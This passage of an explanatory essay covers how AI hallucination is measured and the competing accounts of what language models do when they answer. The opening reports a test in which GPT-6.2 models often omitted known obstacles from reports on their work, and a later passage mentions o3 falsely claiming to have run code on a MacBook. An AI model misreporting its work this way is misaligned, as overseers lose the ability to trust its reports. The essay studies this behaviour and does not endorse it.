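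The test reflects what people really ask, but it covers only conversations where an earlier model made mistakes. A new model that made just as many mistakes in other conversations would seem to have improved. OpenAI warns that error rates on the test are much higher than in normal use, and the company made the comparison with Sol itself.

OpenAI also tested whether models admit when they couldn't do something. It gave them tasks that normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the final replies that didn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two later models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

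Tests of document summaries measure whether the source supports the summary, not whether the summary is true. In the best-known one, from the company Vectara, a model summarises an article using only the information in it, and a separate model judges whether the article supports the summary. A summary that silently corrected a wrong date in the article would fail. The test doesn't penalise a summary for leaving out the main point, and a model can do well by copying sentences. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, who work on Vectara's leaderboard, have tried to make the judging more accurate by showing the judging model examples that people had labelled.

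### Asking the same question ten times

All these tests need a reference answer or a source document. Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to detect likely confabulations without either. It relies on arbitrary guesses changing when a model gets the same question again, as DeepSeek-V3's did about Kalai's birthday.

To calculate semantic entropy, software first has the model answer a question about ten times, sampling at an ordinary temperature. Another language model then compares the answers in pairs and asks whether each one implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" imply each other, so they go into the same group. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

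$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

These are the results for ten answers:

| Size of each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The units are called nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. An entropy of 1.03 nats corresponds to about 2.8 equally likely meanings. Without the grouping, ten differently worded versions of "Paris" would score 2.30, the same as ten different cities. (If the model's token probabilities are available, the method can use those instead of counts.)

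Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. For biographies, they split the text into separate claims, had a model write questions about each claim, and measured how much the answers varied.

High entropy doesn't always mean an error. A model asked to name a French river might say the Seine, the Loire or the Rhône, all of which are correct. Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong, since it isn't obvious whether "regulates fat metabolism" and "transports lipids" describe the same protein function.

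The main limitation of semantic entropy is that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the answers were usually right. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots said 2025 on some days, which is correct because the women's team won one that year, and 2022 on others. Repeating the question exposes that mistake. But some also gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, which had since risen to £9.95. A model that gave the old figure every time would have a semantic entropy of 0.

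### Detecting errors that don't vary

Some later detectors use the same idea with less computation. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer, which removes the need to generate the other nine. Because the classifier learns to predict semantic entropy, it misses the same kinds of error.

Other methods check an answer by asking the model a different question or by asking a different model. Kalai and colleagues cite a method by Agrawal and colleagues for checking references, which asks a model several times who wrote a paper it has just cited. The model tends to list the same authors each time if the paper is real and different authors if it isn't, even when it gives the same title every time. Xue and colleagues compare a model's answers with those of a second model, which can expose a mistake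 that the first model always repeats. This doesn't help if both models learned the mistake from the same web pages.

Detectors can also be trained on fact-checked answers. In 2025, Obeso and colleagues had a language model with web search check the names, dates and references in long answers. They used the results to train classifiers that recognise invented items from the answering model's internal activity as it writes. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Because the training labels come from fact-checking rather than disagreement between answers, the classifier can in principle also learn to recognise errors the model makes consistently. Kazei's warning about small models applies here too, since the classifier may partly be responding to the subject of the text.

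### Mistakes in the tests

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most benchmarks use a language model as the grader. To test this, Monperrus gave five models a list of false statements about himself and asked them which ones appeared in each biography. He scored them with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors they found. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.29, GPT-5.2 0.74, Claude Opus 4.5 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.93. This task was easier than normal grading, where the model doesn't usually have a list of errors to look for.

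Grading mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are false, and a grader catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the true claims. It will flag about 29 claims, about 20 of which are true, and report an error rate of 2.9% instead of 1%. A published rate of 0.8% therefore depends heavily on how often the grader flags true claims.

A grader may also accept an invented fact because it sounds plausible. Li and Shi told their grader to reject known falsehoods and give credit only for facts it could verify. Answers about invented people scored almost nothing, but answers about invented papers scored 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a descriptive title makes some of the content easy to guess. Few benchmarks include a check like this, although it takes little work.

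Some benchmark questions are flawed. For SimpleQA, two people had to agree on each answer before OpenAI accepted the question. *SimpleQA*, a summary of the benchmark, reports that a third person then gave matching answers to 94.4% of a sample of 1,000. A review of the mismatches led to an estimate that about 3% of the questions are flawed. With that many flawed questions, a gap of a point or two near the top doesn't show which model is better.

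Choosing questions for their difficulty also distorts the scores. If testers discard the questions a certain model gets right, its score on the rest will understate its general knowledge. Everyday questions are mostly easier, so the scores are a poor guide to how models do on them.

Models may have seen published test questions in training. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and compared 86 models' scores on the public and private sets. The average difference was only 0.2 points, and models that did well on one set did equally well on the other. This is good evidence that memorised questions did not distort the ranking.

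### How quickly the scores go out of date

Within three weeks, the leaderboard of 1 November 2026 was missing several new flagship models. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

Findings about model behaviour also go out of date. UA.News' *Nowe modele AI niemal przestały wymyślać odwołania akademickie* reports that the behaviours Queen and Zou retested lasted about 16 months on average after they were first described.

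Developers also respond to what the tests reward. Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, and this has begun to happen. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, among the nine tests in its main ranking, so a company that wants first place now has some reason to train its model to decline to answer rather than guess.

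## Competing descriptions of how language models answer

Researchers who accept the same results can still disagree about what a language model is doing when it answers. Some describe it as a parrot that strings words together, others as a blurry copy of the web. Several philosophers call its output bullshit, and many researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks say it builds representations and computes with them. Each description has serious arguments in its favor and leads to predictions that the earlier cases can partly test.

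### Words without meaning

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, say that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning.

Their argument starts with how people talk. A speaker wants to get something across and has some idea of what the listener already knows. The listener works out the meaning partly by guessing what the speaker intends. Training text contains only the words, so they argue that a model can't learn the speaker's intention or assumptions about the listener from it. Readers interpret machine text the same way out of habit, and supply the intention themselves.

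In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described a thought experiment in which two people on separate islands talk through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the islander it is talking to, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

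If this is right, models should do well when familiar wording points to the answer and fail when testers remove those cues. Niven and Kao found this pattern in 2019 with BERT, an early Google model. It scored up to 77% on a test of understanding arguments, largely by relying on words such as "not". When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance. Recommending a walk to the car wash is a similar failure. The invented airline cases also fit this description, since each part of a citation was plausible given the parts before it.

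In the Dallas experiment, swapping Texas features for California ones made Haiku answer "Sacramento", which is harder to reconcile with stitching. Bender and colleagues also wrote that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", a claim about the inside of the network that experiments can contradict. Results about state capitals don't affect their separate claim about communicative intent.

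Critics add that the description covers only pretraining, whereas developers now also train models to prefer accurate answers. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* had already addressed part of this objection in a footnote, arguing that steering a system's output is not the same as giving it an intention. The paper suggests asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Bender kept to her view in *The AI Con* (2025), in which she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

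Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, reach a similar conclusion from the design of transformers. They say a transformer has no way to abstain because it must always produce another token. But a model can abstain by writing "I can't confirm that", and Haiku wrote much the same about the unknown athlete. Their Aristotle example is better. When asked to explain what Aristotle learned from Galileo, a model may give an explanation, even though it can often give both men's dates correctly when asked directly. They accept that leading models now seldom make this mistake, but say that later training only masks the problem. If every improvement counts as masking, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

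### A blurry copy of the web

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, begins with a faulty photocopier. In 2013, a German construction company copied a floor plan showing rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one copy of patches that looked similar and reused it for all of them. The wrong numbers were legible, which made them harder to notice than smudged ones.

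Chiang compares ChatGPT to a copy of the web compressed to a hundredth of its size. Such a copy could keep the gist of the text but not the wording, and software would have to fill the gaps with something plausible. He therefore considers hallucinations to be compression artefacts and "anything but surprising".

Chiang's blurry JPEG metaphor explains errors about obscure facts well and is consistent with Guo and Li's theorem about limited memory. But Chiang also predicted that anyone looking for an exact passage would never find one, and Llama 3.1 70B can write out nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. A defender could keep the metaphor by saying that some parts of the picture are sharper than others, but would have to drop the prediction.

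Mathematicians have long known of an exact link between prediction and compression, but it concerns lossless compression, which recovers every character. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain it using arithmetic coding, a technique that researchers have combined with predictive models since at least 1984, according to *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026). The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. The width of the final interval equals the probability of the whole text, and any number inside it identifies the text. Writing down such a number takes about this many bits:

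$$\text{bits} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The number of bits a language model needs to encode a text is the loss that pretraining reduces, apart from the units and the averaging. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that a model with a lower loss on a text can therefore compress it into fewer bits. A token with a probability of 1% takes 6.6 bits, and one with a probability of 50% takes one bit. A 50-token passage that Llama reproduces half the time also takes about one bit in total, compared with roughly 1,600 bits when stored as ordinary text.

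Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale images and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. These are the compressed sizes as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard program | 48.1% | 68.6% | 38.5% | 48.1% |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
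| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,408.9% |

The last column is so high for Llama because its weights take up 14 gigabytes, far more than the text it is compressing. The result also doesn't show that the weights are a lossy copy of the web, because the decoder needs both the model and the compressed file to recover a text. The file supplies whatever the model failed to predict.

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model that Google DeepMind trained mainly on text, compressed speech recordings to 16.4% of their original size. FLAC, a format designed for audio, compressed them to 30.3%. This result fits poorly with Chiang's description of a language model as a blurry copy of web pages, because such a copy should be of little use for predicting raw audio. The large models were evidently picking up patterns within each recording as they processed it.

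Chiang considers whether good compression might require understanding. The smallest version of a file containing a million sums would probably be a calculator program, which could also do any other sum. He doubts that GPT-3 had found anything like this, because it got only 10% of five-digit problems right and its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1. But Haiku doesn't carry the 1 either and still adds 36 and 59 correctly by another method, so GPT-3's low accuracy is better evidence for his view than the missing carry.

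Chiang also said the analogy should be dropped if models could produce text good enough to train new models on, which he suspected would take a major breakthrough. Microsoft released Phi 4 in December 2024 after training it largely on text that other models had written, so by his test the analogy has at least weakened. The test is not quite decisive, because developers select and check such text, and models deteriorate when trained carelessly on their own output. In a 2024 *New Yorker* essay, Chiang argued instead that ChatGPT isn't really using language because it has no intention to communicate, a view much closer to Bender's.

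### Talk without concern for truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he says that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may say nothing false but misleads people about what he is up to. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. As Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, they call anything produced without regard for truth soft bullshit, and call it hard bullshit if the speaker also tries to deceive people about the nature of the enterprise.

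"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least "soft bullshit", meaning text produced without concern for its truth, whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from a design that aims at convincing text, where truth matters only to the extent that it makes the text more convincing. The label therefore covers right answers as well as wrong ones.

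ChatGPT's assurance that the invented *Varghese* case "does indeed exist" fits this description very well, as does o3's claim to have run code on a MacBook. In both cases the text suited the conversation but had no connection to the facts. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also expected the word "hallucination" to lead engineers to the wrong remedy, because it suggests that a model misperceives something and needs better input. That prediction has held up less well, because web search supplies better input and it reduced hallucination on HalluHard, though more for Claude Opus 4.5 than for GPT-5.2.

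In *Output first*, Wyatt sets out three objections that Gunkel and Coghlan raised in 2025 to calling language models' output "bullshit". First, developers fine-tune some models for correctness, and these appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, comparing a model with a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person, because the human could have cared about the truth. Third, applying the label to every output obscures the difference between a list of five nonexistent articles and a referee's report that finds real flaws in a philosopher's draft.

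Wyatt would judge the output and ignore the process that produced it. On his definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This separates the two examples, but it excludes lucky guesses. A model that guesses an obscure scientist's birthplace and happens to be right has helped the inquiry, so Wyatt would not call the answer bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would, and their verdict is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model's next answer.

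Fisher (2024) gives a version that is easier to test in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She says a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the content is true, and that suitable guardrails can prevent this. Experiments on unknown names provide direct evidence about whether models make such an assessment. Haiku's recognition features assess whether a name is familiar, but its mistake about Andrej Karpathy's paper suggests that they don't assess whether a claim about the person is true.

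Slater and Humphries (2025) renewed their case in *Another reason to call bullshit on AI "hallucinations"*. The label "bullshit" has also spread beyond philosophy. The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury (2026) uses "bullshit machines" in the subtitle of *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, though his section headings include both "Models are Smart" and "Models are Idiots". Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, objects to the label's use in universities because he thinks it undermines efforts there to reduce harm from these tools.

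### A game board inside the network

The evidence for internal models began with a study of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games, each written only as a list of squares. The transformer never saw a board or the rules. In a game that starts F5, D6, C3, for example, Black's move to C3 flips a white disc on D4, but D4 doesn't appear in the list.

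The model's top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, retrained the model without any games that began with it, and then tested the model on those games. The error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity. Its error rate was about 1.7%. A probe can find information that the transformer never uses, so they also changed the activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The transformer's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce, so the transformer could not have been recalling a similar position.

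In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. The model tracks "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of whoever moves next, more than black and white. Other researchers trained a transformer on programs in Karel, a language for teaching beginners, and found that it also represented what the programs did. The correct programs it wrote were on average shorter than those in its training set, which is hard to explain if it was only stitching together pieces of that set.

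If language models work this way too, changing a representation should change the answer in a sensible direction. The swap from Austin to Sacramento and the couplet that ended in "green" both fit this prediction. But unlike text from the web, every game in the Othello training set followed a few exact rules. Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a transformer trained on New York taxi routes gave almost perfect directions, although the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. Its directions became much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours.

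GPT-4's inability to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son suggests similar gaps, since anyone with a proper model of a family could go from mother to son as easily as from son to mother. Interpretability researchers mostly don't claim that language models have internal models that complete. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) credit Haiku with "remarkably general abstractions" but concede that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could describe its mechanisms faithfully. Their account is partly compatible with Chiang's, since a calculator is both an internal model of arithmetic and an excellent way to compress a list of sums.

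### Disagreements about facts and about words

Researchers have traced too few ordinary answers to know how often they depend on steps like Dallas to Texas to Austin and how often on shortcuts. More experiments could measure this. They could also test how much a model's decision to answer depends on the particular claim it is about to make, which would show how far Fisher's description applies.

Researchers disagree about what "understand" means, and more experiments won't settle it. Bender holds that understanding language requires a link between words and something outside them, along with an intention to communicate. Many interpretability researchers require only a representation that plays the right role at the right point in the model's computation. The Sacramento result meets their standard but has no bearing on Bender's.

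Pete Wolfendale, a philosopher whom Belshaw quotes in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it."*, thinks Bender is wrong to call the outputs meaningless. He warns that a word like "meaning" often stands in for other ideas, much as people who say a system can't be conscious often mean that it will never reach some level of intelligence, a prediction that can turn out to be false. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but treats whether models "reason" as unsettled. Chiang has a similar complaint about the term "artificial intelligence". In a 2023 remark posted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says a different phrase in the 1950s might have avoided much of today's confusion.

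The word "know" is clearer when people specify which ability they mean. A model may be able to state a fact in only one direction, or it may have a fact but be unable to detect that it has it or identify where it came from. Researchers can test each of these abilities separately, and the results may differ.

The word "lie" is harder to apply. A liar, on the usual philosophical definition, believes a statement is false and wants the listener to believe it. DeepSeek's guesses at a stranger's birthday don't meet this definition, because the model had no better date to give. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active before wrong answers. This could be a first step towards detecting something like disbelief, but uncertainty would explain it just as well. The definition also requires an intention to deceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think a function acquired in training might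 count as an intention, but they admit this depends on disputed theories of mind.
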